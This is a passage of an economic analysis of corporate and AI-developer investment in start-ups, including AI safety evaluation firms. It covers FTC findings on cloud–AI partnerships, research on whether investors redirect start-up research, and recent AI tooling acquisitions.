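Contracts between investors and start-ups are usually secret, but the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, obtained documents on three of the largest AI partnerships. Its staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. According to public reports the staff collected, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion, Amazon $8 billion and Google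 $2.55 billion.

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the FTC demand written answers and reports from companies without accusing them of breaking the law. In January 2024 it sent orders to all five companies, asking for the agreements, the reasons behind them, and details of oversight rights, regular meetings and decisions about new products. It also requested the companies' own analysis of competition and anything they had given to other governments. The companies supplied material until September 2024. Some terms apply to only one or two of the three partnerships. Staff combined or anonymised confidential details before publishing them, so readers often can't tell which partnership a term came from.

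The agreements gave the cloud companies significant equity and some rights to share revenue, and left open the possibility of buying the developers outright later. Some agreements also gave the cloud company consultation rights, board seats, or exclusive or preferential treatment. More than one restricted the developer's freedom to work with other cloud companies.

The developers also had to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud services. The FTC staff call this "circular spending" and suggest that it may reduce how much the investor could lose. For example, an investor might put in $1 billion and require the developer to spend $700 million of it on the investor's computing services. If those services cost the investor $420 million to supply, it has paid a net $720 million for $1 billion of shares.

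Depending on the partnership, the investors gained access to intellectual property, financial data, data on model performance, and customer numbers and revenue. Some partners could place engineers in each other's companies. In its summary of the study, the FTC quotes a cloud company that described this information as a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure". According to another internal document, the company would "more quickly learn the 'art'" of refining such models by working with a developer than by waiting for its own models to mature. This is direct evidence of private access, and it shows that learning was part of the purpose of at least one deal.

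The FTC did not establish what the companies did with everything they learned, and it left open how cloud companies share information among their investment, cloud and AI development teams. A company might use a developer's figures only to plan its data centres, or it might use them to improve a competing model.

Two of the commissioners objected to the report's discussion of such possibilities. Ferguson (2025) explains in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that he voted to publish the report because the company documents added to public knowledge, but dissented from its fifth section, on possible future effects. He argued that the study could not support broad conclusions about the industry, or even about the three partnerships it covered, because it had taken less than a year and covered so few. He told readers to skip the section or read it "with tremendous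 skepticism".

Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, also dissented from that section and shared Ferguson's concerns. She still thought the report left no doubt that the three cloud companies play a significant role in shaping AI products and markets. She was interested in a question the report left unanswered, which was whether contracts between these companies might contain design requirements that restrict free speech.

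The two commissioners' objection is a fair criticism of the report's predictions, and the staff themselves said that analyzing the effects on competition was beyond the report's scope. The objection does not weaken the findings about the contracts' terms, which come from an earlier section that neither opposed. However, those findings do not easily apply to small research companies, because an investor that contributes billions of dollars and most of a developer's computing can demand far more than one that buys 5% of an evaluation company for $1 million.

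Exclusivity has since loosened in some of these deals, while spending commitments have grown. In January 2025 Microsoft announced that its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity had become a right of first refusal. It gave up that right too when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, and OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. In November 2025 Anthropic, which already had Amazon and Google as cloud partners, agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft.

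### The disclosure problem

Before signing any of these contracts, a start-up has to explain how its technology works, because an investor will not pay for technology it cannot assess. If the investor is able to build the technology itself, it may learn enough to do without the start-up. The economist Kenneth Arrow described the general problem in 1962: a buyer cannot judge information without seeing it, and after seeing it no longer needs to pay for it.

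Unlike an ordinary venture fund, a corporate investor often has a product team that could copy the company's idea. The knowledge that makes the investor a useful partner also makes it better able to do this. Patents help only where they are hard to work around, and an interpretability method might be easy to reproduce after one good explanation.

Dushnitsky and Shaver (2009), in *Limitations to Interorganizational Knowledge Acquisition*, studied which corporations invested in which start-ups. Being in the same industry made a deal less likely where legal protection for inventions was weak, and more likely where it was strong. One would expect this pattern if founders avoid investors who could copy their inventions except when the law makes copying difficult.

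In *Swimming with Sharks*, Katila, Rosenberger and Eisenhardt (2008) studied five US technology industries over 25 years. They found that founders accepted risky corporate partners when the founders needed large amounts of money or manufacturing capacity, which established firms were especially able to provide. Founders were also more willing if they could defend themselves through secrecy or timing, for instance by approaching a corporation only once their technology was more mature.

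Both studies predate the current AI industry, but their reasoning fits it fairly well. An interpretability company that wants to study a private model has a strong reason to accept the model's developer as an investor. An evaluation company would benefit less from the developer's knowledge, and a leak of its tests would do it more harm. It could show an investor the results of old tests and keep the current questions secret.

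An investor can also harm a start-up without copying it. Global Venturing's *Stanford case study* describes Workboard, which sells software for setting and tracking company goals. Microsoft invested in its four funding rounds from Series A to Series D, then bought its competitor Ally.io in 2021. Workboard's founder then had to compete with one of her largest investors. The case does not show that Microsoft used confidential information from Workboard, but a company that knows one start-up's customers, prices and plans can better judge what that start-up's rival is worth.

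### What a small stake does not give

An investor with 5% of the shares and no board seat can't appoint or dismiss the chief executive, choose research projects or stop the company from publishing. It has no automatic right to see test questions, raw results, computer code or other customers' secrets. Basic information rights cover financial reports. To get technical data, the investor needs another agreement, such as the licences and commercial contracts in the three partnerships the FTC studied. It also can't force the other owners to sell the company, and it can veto a sale only if it holds enough of the preferred shares or has negotiated a separate right.

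An AI developer's announcement of a small investment is weak evidence that the developer controls the research. It is also weak evidence that the research is independent, because press releases seldom mention side letters or observer seats.

Investors can influence a start-up without any contractual right by refusing to invest again. Fan points out that a corporate investor may stop funding a start-up that is making good progress if its success no longer suits the parent company. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East warns that a main investor's refusal can be fatal, since outsiders may conclude that it has quietly noticed a problem. A founder who expects to need money in nine months has a reason to keep the investor happy, even if it owns only 5% of her company and has no vote on her decisions.

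## Whether corporate investors change what start-ups work on

A founder who wants to keep an investor happy has to know what the investor wants. A start-up's success can help or hurt a corporate investor's own products, and this effect may be much larger than any profit the investor makes on its shares.

### When an investor gains from holding a start-up back

Hellmann (2002), in *A theory of strategic venture investing*, modelled an investor that can create synergies with a start-up but may also have a conflict of interest with its founder. In simplified form, the investor's payoff is:

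share owned × value of the start-up + effect on the investor's own business

An independent fund has no other business, so for such a fund the last term is zero.

Suppose a corporation owns 10% of a start-up that will be worth 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. If success also brings the corporation 5 in extra profit from its own products, its payoff is 10 + 5 = 15. An independent fund with the same stake would get 10, so the corporation has more reason to help. But if the start-up's success would reduce the corporation's own profits by 15, its payoff is 10 − 15 = −5. The corporation would then prefer the start-up to fail, and could make failure more likely by no longer introducing it to customers or by declining to join the next funding round.

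A corporate investor wants a start-up to succeed only if its stake would be worth more than the loss that success would cause to its own business. With a 10% stake in a company worth 100, the investor breaks even at a loss of 10. If the loss is 15, it has to own more than 15% before it wants the company to succeed. A small stake gives an investor few rights, but also little reason to protect the start-up when their interests conflict.

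The corporation also has to consider what would happen without its help. If the start-up will reach a value of 80 anyway, and the corporation will lose 15 in either case, helping the start-up reach 100 earns the corporation an extra 2, so it should help even though the start-up is a competitor.

| Situation (illustrative, 10% stake) | Payoff if the investor helps | Payoff if it withholds support | Better choice |
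|---|---|---|---|
| Independent fund | 10 | 0 | Help |
| Success adds 5 to the investor's own profits | 15 | 0 | Help |
| Success takes 15 from the investor's own profits | −5 | 0 | Withhold |
| The start-up reaches 80 without help, and the investor loses 15 either way | −5 | −7 | Help |

Hellmann concluded that a founder should take corporate money if the start-up complements the investor's business, and money from an independent fund if it is a mild substitute. For a strong substitute, he recommended a syndicate, in which several investors share the deal. As the table suggests, the other investors can supply the help that the corporation would withhold, and the corporation's stake gives it something to lose if it attacks the start-up.

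A working-paper version, *A Theory of Corporate Venture Investing*, explains why contracts don't solve the problem. If a contract could cover everything the investor might do, the founder would always accept corporate money. In practice, a contract can require an investor to provide an engineer for ten hours a month, but it can't make the engineer try hard.

The corporation could also persuade the start-up to make something else. Suppose the start-up could switch to a product that would make it worth 90 instead of 100 but would not reduce the corporation's profits. The corporation's payoff would rise from −5 to 9, a gain of 14. The other owners, who hold 90% of the shares, would lose 9. The corporation could pay them 10 to switch and still be better off by 4. Redirection can happen without any pressure, because both sides may profit from it. Customers who would have bought the original product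 lose out, but they have no part in the negotiation.

Some evidence suggests that founders expect these conflicts. In *Financial Contracting with Strategic Investors* (2007), Masulis and Nahata found that start-ups got higher valuations from corporate investors that competed with them. They attributed this to moral hazard, the risk that one party to a deal will later act in its own interest at the other's expense. The higher valuation compensates the founder for that risk.

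Corporations can benefit from start-ups that fail. *From Failure to Innovation* (Zhang, 2025) found that failed start-ups with corporate investors held a higher proportion of patents in areas that were new to the parent company. Parents were more likely to cite those patents when they introduced unfamiliar technology, and later explored neighbouring areas themselves. Failure therefore hurts a corporate investor less than an independent fund, though this doesn't mean that the parents caused the failures.

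### Fewer patents but more citations

The model shows what an investor might want. To find out what happens in practice, economists usually count patents. A patent gives an inventor a temporary exclusive right to an invention in return for a public description of it. Patents are convenient for research because each one lists its date, its owner and the earlier patents it builds on.

The most recent large study is *Corporate venture capital and start-up innovation in the digital age*, an OECD working paper by Berger, Calligaris and colleagues (2026). They used a database of nearly 4.5 million companies founded between 2000 and 2025, which links funding rounds to patents, trademarks, accounts and sales of companies. They followed more than 44,000 start-ups and the investments of the 240 corporate programmes described earlier, and compared start-ups that had received corporate money with similar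 ones funded only by other venture investors.

After their first corporate investment, start-ups filed fewer patents relative to the comparison group, though they may still have filed more than before. For example, if corporate-backed companies went from four patents a year to five while the others went from four to seven, the study would show a relative fall of two. The gap was widest when the investor came from a highly digital industry, so the result is more relevant to AI than an average across all industries would be.

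The patents of corporate-backed start-ups also received more citations, including patents filed before the corporation invested. The investor can't have improved those earlier inventions. The OECD suggests that corporate investment makes existing technology more visible. If a large chipmaker buys part of a small company, engineers elsewhere may read the company's patents for the first time. The investor might also have picked inventions that were about to become important and would have been cited without its money.

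The OECD offers two possible explanations for the combination of fewer patents and more citations. The first is that companies are investing more in start-ups whose products complement their own. This investment makes the start-ups' technology better known at first, but over time the start-ups may fit their research to the investor's needs and avoid more independent or disruptive work, which would be redirection. The second is that large digital companies now invest more for profit, and that investors who want profit end up with fewer but potentially more important inventions.

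The second explanation has a weakness. Ordinary venture funds care even more about profit than corporate investors do, so if the profit motive reduced patenting, their start-ups should have filed fewer patents too. This explanation might help explain why corporate investors behave differently now than they did in the 1990s, but it does less to explain why their start-ups now file fewer patents than those with ordinary investors. The first explanation fits the comparison better, although the patent counts don't show what the start-ups would have researched without corporate investors.

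A third possibility is that start-ups file patents partly to attract investors. Mohammadi (2020) studied a US law, the American Inventors Protection Act, that required public disclosure of patent applications, and found that disclosure made corporate funding significantly more likely. Berger and colleagues found that start-ups with larger and more cited patent portfolios were more likely to get corporate money, particularly from investors in another country or industry, who know less about them. Once a corporation has invested, another patent is less useful for attracting investment, so the start-up might file fewer patents while doing the same research.

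Patenting can also fall regardless of who owns a company's shares. For example, a company may file ten patents in the year it perfects its main invention and three the next. If corporations tend to invest just after such a burst, patenting will fall afterwards even if the investors do nothing. The result therefore depends on how closely the comparison companies resemble the corporate-backed ones, including in when they filed their earlier patents.

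### Why an earlier study found the opposite

Chemmanur, Loutskina and Tian (2014), in *Corporate Venture Capital, Value Creation, and Innovation*, found that corporate investors were better for innovation than independent ones. Their main sample was 2,129 venture-backed companies that went public between 1980 and 2004, of which 462 had a corporate investor. Those 462 produced 26.9% more patents than the rest in the three years before going public, and 44.9% more in the four years starting with the year of the listing. Their patents also received 17.6% more citations in the first period and 13.2% more in the second.

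These figures adjust for differences in industry, size, research spending and several other characteristics. Without those adjustments the gap is much larger, at an average of 4.0 patents a year against 1.6. As a check, Chemmanur and colleagues matched each corporate-backed company with a similar one that had only independent investors. The differences stayed almost the same, at about 25% before the listing and 45% after it.

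Companies that go public are unusually successful, so a study limited to them could mislead. If corporations let only the most inventive companies they backed go public, those companies would look inventive even if corporate investors did nothing for the rest. The authors therefore also studied all venture-backed companies, including those that failed or were acquired. Companies whose first round came from a corporate investor were at first about as innovative as the others, but became more innovative than them over the next five years.

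Chemmanur and colleagues offer two reasons. Start-ups were more innovative when their technology was close to that of the investor's parent company, perhaps because the parent could give better advice. Corporate investors were also more tolerant of failure, as measured by how long they kept funding a start-up before giving up on it. The second reason is hard to reconcile with the short lives of many corporate venture units. An investor may be patient with a struggling start-up while the unit exists and still abandon all of its start-ups when a new chief executive closes the unit.

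| | Chemmanur and colleagues | Berger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 1980 to 2004 | Companies founded from 2000 to 2025 |
| Start-ups | 2,129 companies that went public, plus a wider set of venture-backed companies | More than 44,000 around the world |
| Corporate investors | 926 | 240 programmes of large corporations |
| Patents, compared with start-ups without corporate investors | More | Fewer after the investment |
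| Citations | More | More |

Both results could be right. The earlier sample ends in 2004, before a few very large digital companies came to dominate corporate investing. The two studies also start at different points in a company's life. The wider analysis by Chemmanur and colleagues starts with a company's first investment from any venture investor, when it may have no patents and its patent record can hardly get worse. Berger and colleagues start with the first corporate investment, which often goes to a company that already has a strong collection of patents.

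The benefit also varied by industry. Chemmanur and colleagues found it mainly among companies in drugs, medical instruments and chemicals, and among those in computers, communications and electrical equipment. In software and internet applications, companies with corporate investors did not appear to be more innovative than the others. A start-up developing a drug may need the parent's laboratories and its experience with regulators, while a software company can often manage with rented computers. Software is the industry closest to AI safety work, and it is where the positive result is weakest and the newer study's negative result is strongest.

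Neither study settles whether the investor caused the difference. Chemmanur and colleagues think the investor's influence is a more likely explanation than selection, but say they cannot rule selection out. *Harvesting or nurturing*, a European study of start-ups from 27 countries that raised venture money between 2004 and 2019, finds that corporate investors tended to choose companies that were already stronger in green innovation. A researcher who looked only at the portfolios after the investment could easily have credited the investors with inventions made before they invested.

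### Using unrelated profits as a lottery

Ideally, an economist would assign corporate investors to start-ups at random. Wang tried to approximate this using the parent companies' accounts. The method relies on most corporate venture units spending their parent's money, which lets them invest more after a profitable year.

A corporation that sells printers and hospital equipment might have a venture unit considering a start-up that makes heart monitors. If printer sales are unexpectedly good that year, the unit gets a larger budget and buys a stake, which it could not do in a bad year for printers. Printer sales are unrelated to the quality of the heart monitor, so start-ups the unit considers in good years and in bad years should have similar prospects. If they later turn out differently, the investment is a plausible cause. Economists call a source of chance variation like printer sales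 an instrument.

Wang left out the cash flow of any division related to the start-up's industry, then removed the part of the remaining cash flow that rose and fell with that industry. Wang then multiplied the result by the predicted chance that the corporation would invest in the start-up, because extra money matters more to a start-up that the venture unit would seriously consider. The prediction used earlier information, such as the start-up's patents, its previous funding, and how closely its business resembled the unit's past investments.

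The method needs published accounts that show cash flow by division. Wang's full sample has 1,941 corporate funds, but the accounts were available for only 395 of them, which represent 55.5% of the capital. Privately held developers are missing, so the analysis could not have included investments by OpenAI or Anthropic even if they had happened earlier. The results on failures and stock-market listings cover only start-ups that first raised money by 2012, to allow at least ten years to observe the outcome.

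### A number that cannot be right

In the version of the paper dated 21 October 2024, a simple comparison shows that start-ups with corporate investors were 10 percentage points more likely to go public. The cash-flow method gives a larger estimate, in which the chance of a listing rises by 2.87 percentage points for each percentage point added to the chance of a corporate investment.

If the estimate is taken literally, a start-up whose chance of getting an investment rose from zero to 100% would become 287 percentage points more likely to go public. The average start-up in this sample had a 14% chance of going public, so its chance could rise by at most 86 points.

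Wang instead describes the result for very small changes. In a given year, the average chance that a particular corporation invested in a particular start-up was only 0.6%. A 1% relative increase in that chance would bring a relative increase of about 0.1% in the chance of a listing. This is the same estimate on a smaller scale, so it sounds more reasonable but doesn't explain why the estimate is so large.

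Random error doesn't explain it either. The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.5 to 4.2, and even 1.5 is impossible as an effect on a probability, which can't rise by more than 1. When the cash-flow measure rises by one unit, the chance of an investment rises by 0.073 and the chance of a listing by 0.21. The estimate of about 2.9 is 0.21 divided by 0.073. But even if an investment turned certain failure into a certain listing, an extra 0.073 chance of investment could add no more than 0.073 to the chance of a listing, so almost two-thirds of the 0.21 rise must have another source.

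One likely source of bias is the predicted chance of investment, which is part of the instrument. Suppose two start-ups meet the same corporation in a year when it has spare cash of 10. If the predicted chance is 1% for one and 3% for the other, the instrument is 0.1 for the first and 0.3 for the second. The whole difference comes from the start-ups themselves, and the more attractive one was probably more likely to go public anyway. Wang adjusts for several characteristics, including age, patents and past funding, but the adjustment may be incomplete. Timing could add to the problem, because a parent with plenty of cash might invest a year later, and the analysis would not count that as an investment in the current year.

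The estimate is therefore some evidence that corporate investment helps start-ups go public, but it gives very little indication of how large the effect is. The same caution applies to the paper's findings on research.

### Disruptive patents in the investor's own market

Wang classified start-ups' patents in two ways. A patent was related to the investor if its technical class was linked to one of the parent company's industries. It was disruptive if its text scored in the top tenth on a measure of fast-changing technology that tends to replace existing products, and complementary otherwise. Wang then examined the patents each start-up filed in the five years after a possible investment.

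Disruptive patents in the investor's own field fell among start-ups that received corporate money before their Series A round. Wang found no significant fall in any other group. Among the most mature start-ups, both disruptive and complementary patents rose in fields unrelated to the investor, and there was weaker evidence that complementary patents rose in the investor's field. Wang interprets these results to mean that corporations discourage inventions that threaten their core market and encourage the rest, as Hellmann's model would predict. Of all the large-sample results, this one looks most like redirection.

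Corporate investors may have more influence when they invest early, because they can buy a larger part of the company and have more time to shape its plans. Later on, other investors can resist them. An AI developer's seed investment in an evaluation company would therefore carry a greater risk of influence than a later investment.

The estimate again makes no literal sense. It is a fall of 5.21 disruptive patents, but the average was 0.037, or about one patent for every 27 pairs of start-up and investor. Since a start-up cannot file fewer than zero patents, the estimate could be right only if the affected start-ups would have filed at least five such patents each without the investment, about 140 times the average.

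The conclusion that only disruptive patents suffered is also less certain than it seems. The estimated fall in complementary patents in the investor's field was 43, about 108 times the average of 0.40, so the two falls are not very different in proportion. The fall in complementary patents was not statistically significant because the estimate was less precise. Early corporate investment may have reduced all patenting in the investor's field, not just disruptive patents.

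Business failure might explain some of the fall in patents. Wang found that early corporate investment made start-ups more likely to fail, and a company that has closed files no patents. If failure were the whole explanation, patents in unrelated fields should have fallen too, but the estimates for those fields are too imprecise to show whether they did. If a start-up failed because its investor withheld support, the conflict in Hellmann's model would still have harmed it, although nobody would have redirected its research.

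If corporate investors choose more attractive start-ups and the method doesn't fully correct for this, the bias should usually make these investors look better, because attractive start-ups tend to file more patents. The study instead found a fall in disruptive patents, which makes this bias a less likely explanation. However, other studies disagree. Wang cites a 2017 paper by Kim and Park, which found that early corporate funding promoted innovation but reduced listings, and a 2024 paper by Liu, which found increases in both. It is plausible that corporate investors redirect early-stage start-ups, but the case still depends heavily on one working paper.

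### What patents miss in AI safety work

Many start-ups never appear in patent data. Chemmanur and colleagues note that many companies in their main sample never filed a patent, although all of them were successful enough to go public. They acknowledge that young companies in some industries may avoid patents for competitive reasons. They also note an average delay of about two years between a patent application and the grant, so a study that relies on granted patents would miss much of what start-ups did after recent AI investments.

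AI safety companies have particular reasons not to patent. An evaluation company often needs to keep its questions secret. Interpretability researchers tend to publish papers and free software, which spread faster than patents and help them recruit. Goodfire, for example, could change its entire research programme without changing its patent count. AI security companies sell more conventional software, so patents may describe their work somewhat better.

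Patents also can't show a test that a company decided not to run. Suppose an evaluation company has the staff for six projects a year and replaces a study of how its investor's model deceives users with one on coding errors. It still produces six accurate reports, and an outsider would see nothing wrong.

The division into complements and substitutes is also harder to apply, because an evaluation can be both. A good result helps the developer sell its model, while a bad one can delay the release. For example, a developer might gain 5 from a published test if its model does well and lose 15 if the test reveals a serious flaw.

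| Test (illustrative) | Chance that the model does well | Expected effect on the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Routine test, published | 95% | 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 15 = +4 |
| Demanding test, published | 50% | 0.50 × 5 − 0.50 × 15 = −5 |

Both tests come from the same evaluation company, but the developer gains from one and loses from the other. If the developer owns 10% of that company, the demanding test would have to add more than 50 to the company's value to make up for the developer's expected loss.

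A developer should want more demanding research if outsiders don't see the results, because it can fix a flaw found before release and may avoid a much more expensive failure later. If early discovery saves 20, and the demanding test finds a flaw half the time, a private test is worth 10 to the developer. This kind of investor could make models safer and still leave the public knowing less about them. Its effect on research would then look good if we counted difficult tests, but bad if we counted only published ones.

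Interpretability research can also either help or hurt the investor. A method that reduces false answers makes the investor's model more valuable, but if it works just as well on free, openly published models, some customers may no longer need the investor's. Whether the investor benefits then depends on which models the start-up chooses to support, and patent classes would not show that choice.

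### How to recognise redirection

To show that corporate investors change what start-ups work on, researchers need to compare the start-ups they fund with similar ones that have other investors. Suppose ten evaluation companies take money from AI developers and ten similar ones take money from independent funds. At the start, both groups spend 40% of their staff time on tests of dangerous abilities. Two years later, the first group spends 20% and the second spends 35%. The smaller fall in the second group suggests that 5 points of the first group's 20-point fall would have happened anyway, perhaps because customers wanted other tests. The investors might be responsible for the remaining 15.

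Even those 15 points could reflect selection. Companies that already planned to give up this work may have found developers' money more attractive, or easier to get. Research plans dated before the negotiations would help to separate selection from investor influence. A company that dropped a project soon after the investment would be much stronger evidence of influence if it had already hired specialists and bought equipment for the project than if it had only mentioned the idea on its website.

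There may never be enough evaluation companies for a good comparison between groups, but researchers can sometimes make a comparison within a single company. Imagine an evaluator that tests models from three developers, one of which then invests in it. Before the investment, it published eight out of ten reports on each developer. Afterwards, it publishes five out of ten on the investor's models and still eight out of ten on each of the others. A general decision to publish less would not explain this, because it would have affected all three. With only ten reports each, the difference could easily be due to chance, so researchers would need several years of records or similar results from other companies.

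Chance events can also help researchers isolate an investor's influence, as in Wang's study. If a developer's new finance chief cancels the venture budget just before several deals close, researchers can compare the start-ups that lost the funding with those that signed a month earlier. The two groups should have had similar research plans, and the timing of the cancellation had nothing to do with their work.

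Internal documents could settle an individual case without statistics. The clearest proof would be a message in which the investor asks the company to drop a project, followed by a decision to drop it with no scientific or commercial reason in the company's records. A lack of such messages would not prove that the research was free of influence, because founders may guess what an investor wants and act on it unasked. One critical report about the investor's model would not prove it either, since the company might have dropped others. To find those, an outsider would need the list of tests the company had planned before it knew who its investor would be.

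## How often investment leads to acquisition, and what happens afterwards

Buyers usually announce takeovers, so outsiders can observe them more easily than changes in research plans. People often describe a corporate venture investor's first stake in a company as a trial before a full purchase.

### Few corporations buy the start-ups they fund

In the study of 44,000 start-ups described earlier, those with corporate funding were acquired more often than comparable ones with ordinary venture funding. But the OECD's *What is corporate venture capital and why does it matter?* (2026) reports that the buyer was rarely the corporation that had invested, and suggests that corporate funding makes a start-up more visible to other buyers.

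According to an unofficial online summary of the paper by Berger and colleagues, corporate investors buy 5% of the start-ups they fund. Elsewhere, the summary gives this figure as 5% of only those that reach an exit, such as a sale or a stock-market listing. If 1,000 start-ups took corporate money and 500 reached an exit, their investors would buy 50 on the first reading and 25 on the second, so the figure is only a rough guide. The summary also attributes almost all of the extra takeovers to start-ups whose corporate investor came from a highly digital industry.

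American figures are similar. Gao's *The CVC paradox*, a PitchBook study of 25 years of US deals, found that corporate investors had bought few of their portfolio companies. *Unveiling the Unexpected Paths of CVC-Backed Startups*, a blog post by the software vendor FounderNest, puts the share below 4% since 2000 and at 2% for 2018. In Wang's data, parent companies bought 3.03% of the start-ups they had funded. These sources count different groups of companies, but they all suggest that well over nine in ten corporate investments do not end with the investor buying the start-up.

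Sometimes the buyer is the investor's competitor. For example, the OpenAI Startup Fund was an early investor in Cursor, but SpaceX, whose AI division competes with OpenAI, bought Cursor's parent company for $60 billion in shares, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026). In the takeovers Wang examined where the buyer was a listed US company with a known industry code, the buyer came from the same narrow industry as the corporate investor's parent in 11.4% of cases, compared with 7.1% when Wang included corporations that had not invested.

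### How investment can raise a very small chance

An investment can still make a purchase much more likely. Wang paired each corporation with every active start-up in the fields where it invested, including those it had not funded. Corporations eventually bought 3.03% of the start-ups they had funded, about 25 times the 0.12% rate across all pairs.

| Per 10,000 pairs of a corporation and a start-up | Corporation bought the start-up | Corporation did not buy it |
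|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 12 | 9,988 |
| Pairs in which the corporation had invested | 303 | 9,697 |

The OECD's result and Wang's are compatible because a corporation is very unlikely to buy any particular start-up, so even a 25-fold increase leaves the chance at about one in 33.

Much of the increase may come from how investors choose companies. A bank that invests in fraud detection is probably already interested in buying companies in that field. If it would have bought 2% of its chosen start-ups without investing first, the investment explains only about one of the three percentage points, and the bank's choice of companies explains the other two.

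Wang's cash-flow method, which uses profits from unrelated divisions as a source of random variation, gives a larger effect. Each percentage point added to the chance of an investment raises the chance of the parent buying the start-up by 0.44 points, so taken literally, going from no investment to a certain one would raise it by 44 points. Since parents bought only 3.03% of the start-ups they funded, the estimate could apply to at most about 7% of investments (3.03 ÷ 44). The estimate supports the idea that investing makes a purchase more likely, but it is a poor guide to the size of the effect.

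In a simple comparison, Wang found, as the OECD did, that start-ups with corporate money were more likely to be taken over, whether by their investor or another company. The cash-flow method instead suggests, with weak statistical support, that corporate money slightly reduces takeovers because more of the start-ups go public. The increase in start-ups going public was smaller when the investor was among the most active 10% in its industry, and start-ups with these investors were more likely to be taken over. A start-up may find it harder to stay independent if its investor already has stakes in many of the companies around it.

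### A low purchase rate does not rule out a wish to buy

A corporation can invest in start-ups mainly for the chance to acquire them and still acquire very few. Suppose it buys stakes in 100 start-ups for $1 million each and later acquires three of them. If its early knowledge makes each acquisition worth $40 million more, the corporation gains $120 million from stakes that cost $100 million. It can also sell its shares in the other 97.

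The contract terms that corporate investors request fit this explanation. A right of first notice, for example, would be of little use to an investor with no interest in buying. Investors usually don't buy, but we can't tell from the purchase rate what they hoped for when they signed.

The summary of Berger and colleagues' paper gives some reasons why investors may not acquire the start-ups they fund. A large technology company may want many small firms to build products for its platform, and founders may stay away if the company keeps buying the successful ones. An investor that mainly wants a profit can also help a start-up grow and then sell its stake when another company buys the start-up.

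In *Corporate venture capital and the returns to acquiring portfolio companies*, Benson and Ziedonis (2010) studied 61 leading corporate investors from 1987 to 2003. About one in five of the start-ups these investors bought was a company they had already funded. This is consistent with the low purchase rates above, which are shares of the companies funded rather than of the start-ups bought. For example, if a corporation buys six of its 200 portfolio companies (3%) and 24 start-ups it never funded, portfolio companies make up 20% of its 30 purchases.

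Benson and Ziedonis found that shareholders lost money on average when the corporate investors they studied announced that they were buying their own portfolio companies. Shareholders tended to gain when the same corporations bought other start-ups. This is surprising, since an investor should know more about a company it has already funded. They thought the most likely explanations were overconfidence and managers' private interests. For instance, a venture manager who had recommended a start-up might support overpaying for it to avoid the embarrassment of a loss.

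These results measure how the stock market reacted to each announcement, so they reflect investors' expectations rather than the eventual value of the technology. Researchers can't repeat the test on a developer whose shares aren't publicly traded.

### What happens to research after a takeover

*Acquisitions and their effect on start-up innovation* (Berger, Calligaris and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence, using company data from 60 countries for 2001 to 2021. Companies tended to buy highly innovative start-ups whose technology was close to their own. After the takeover, the start-ups filed fewer patents, and the buyers did not file enough extra patents to make up the difference. The paper raises the concern that some companies may buy start-ups to reduce competition rather than to develop the technology.

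A start-up's patenting may fall after an acquisition because its research has moved into the buyer's laboratories. If a company that files 2,000 patents a year bought a start-up that files five, and all of the start-up's research continued under the buyer's name, the buyer's total would rise by only 0.25%, which could easily be lost in normal yearly variation. Buyers may also choose start-ups just after a burst of inventions, when patenting would have slowed anyway.

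The effects of acquisition are clearer in drug development, because companies have to report progress on individual projects. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) found that buyers were less likely to continue drug projects that overlapped with their existing products than projects that did not, particularly when the buyer faced little competition. It estimates that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions in its sample were "killer acquisitions", in which the buyer stopped a project to prevent future competition.

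Suppose a new drug would earn 60 but cost 20 to finish, and would reduce an established company's profit from its own drug by 50. An independent start-up would finish it and gain 40. If the established company owned the project, finishing it would bring 60 − 20 − 50 = −10, so the company would stop the project. To avoid the competition, it would pay up to 50 for the start-up, which is more than the 40 the start-up could earn by itself. Both companies could gain from the sale, but patients would lose a treatment.

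The same incentive can exist in software, but ending a software project usually does less to limit competition, because competitors can rebuild many programs without clinical trials and can legally copy open-source code. An AI company might also close a start-up's product to move its engineers to other work. Users lose the product either way, but researchers need to distinguish closures that remove a competitor from those that reassign scarce staff.

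### Eight purchases in AI

The following purchases, all announced in 2025 or 2026, involve companies that made tools to test, secure or build AI systems. They illustrate different kinds of buyers and outcomes, but the table can't show how often each outcome occurs, because famous companies are easier to find and small purchases may go unannounced. "None known" means public accounts of the target's funding do not name the buyer as an investor.

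| Target and year of announcement | Buyer | Earlier stake | What happened to the product | Support for rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights & Biases (2025) | CoreWeave | None known | Continues under its own name | Works with many developers' models |
| Protect AI (2025) | Palo Alto Networks | None known | Joined the buyer's AI security products | Buyer does not train frontier models |
| Lakera (2025) | Check Point | None known | Joined the buyer's AI security products | Buyer does not train frontier models |
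| Vercept (2026) | Anthropic | None known | Closed | None |
| Promptfoo (2026) | OpenAI | None known | Open-source tool continues, with a version inside OpenAI's platform | Still runs other developers' models |
| Stainless (2026) | Anthropic | None known | Public products to close | Customers keep code they already have |
| Hugging Face (2026) | Nvidia | Yes | Sale not yet complete | Promised |
| Opaque Systems (2026) | Anthropic | None known | No announced plan | No announced plan |

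The first three buyers had no frontier model of their own to favour. Weights & Biases makes software that records how AI models perform during training and testing, and CoreWeave rents out computers for training them. CoreWeave might prefer customers to use its cloud, but it gains little if the software makes one developer's model look worse than another's. Palo Alto Networks and Check Point sell security products to businesses that use many different models, so supporting all of those models helps sales.

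Of the six buyers, only Nvidia is known to have been a shareholder beforehand. Anthropic had instead been a customer of some of the companies it bought. Stainless had produced all of Anthropic's official software libraries since the early days of its developer service, according to Anthropic (2026). CNA's *Anthropic acquires developer tool startup Bun to scale AI coding* reported that Anthropic had also used Bun, a developer toolkit it bought in December 2025, for several months before the deal. Even without owning shares, a customer learns whether a company's software works and how quickly its team fixes problems, which may be more useful than the financial reports an investor receives.

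### Promptfoo

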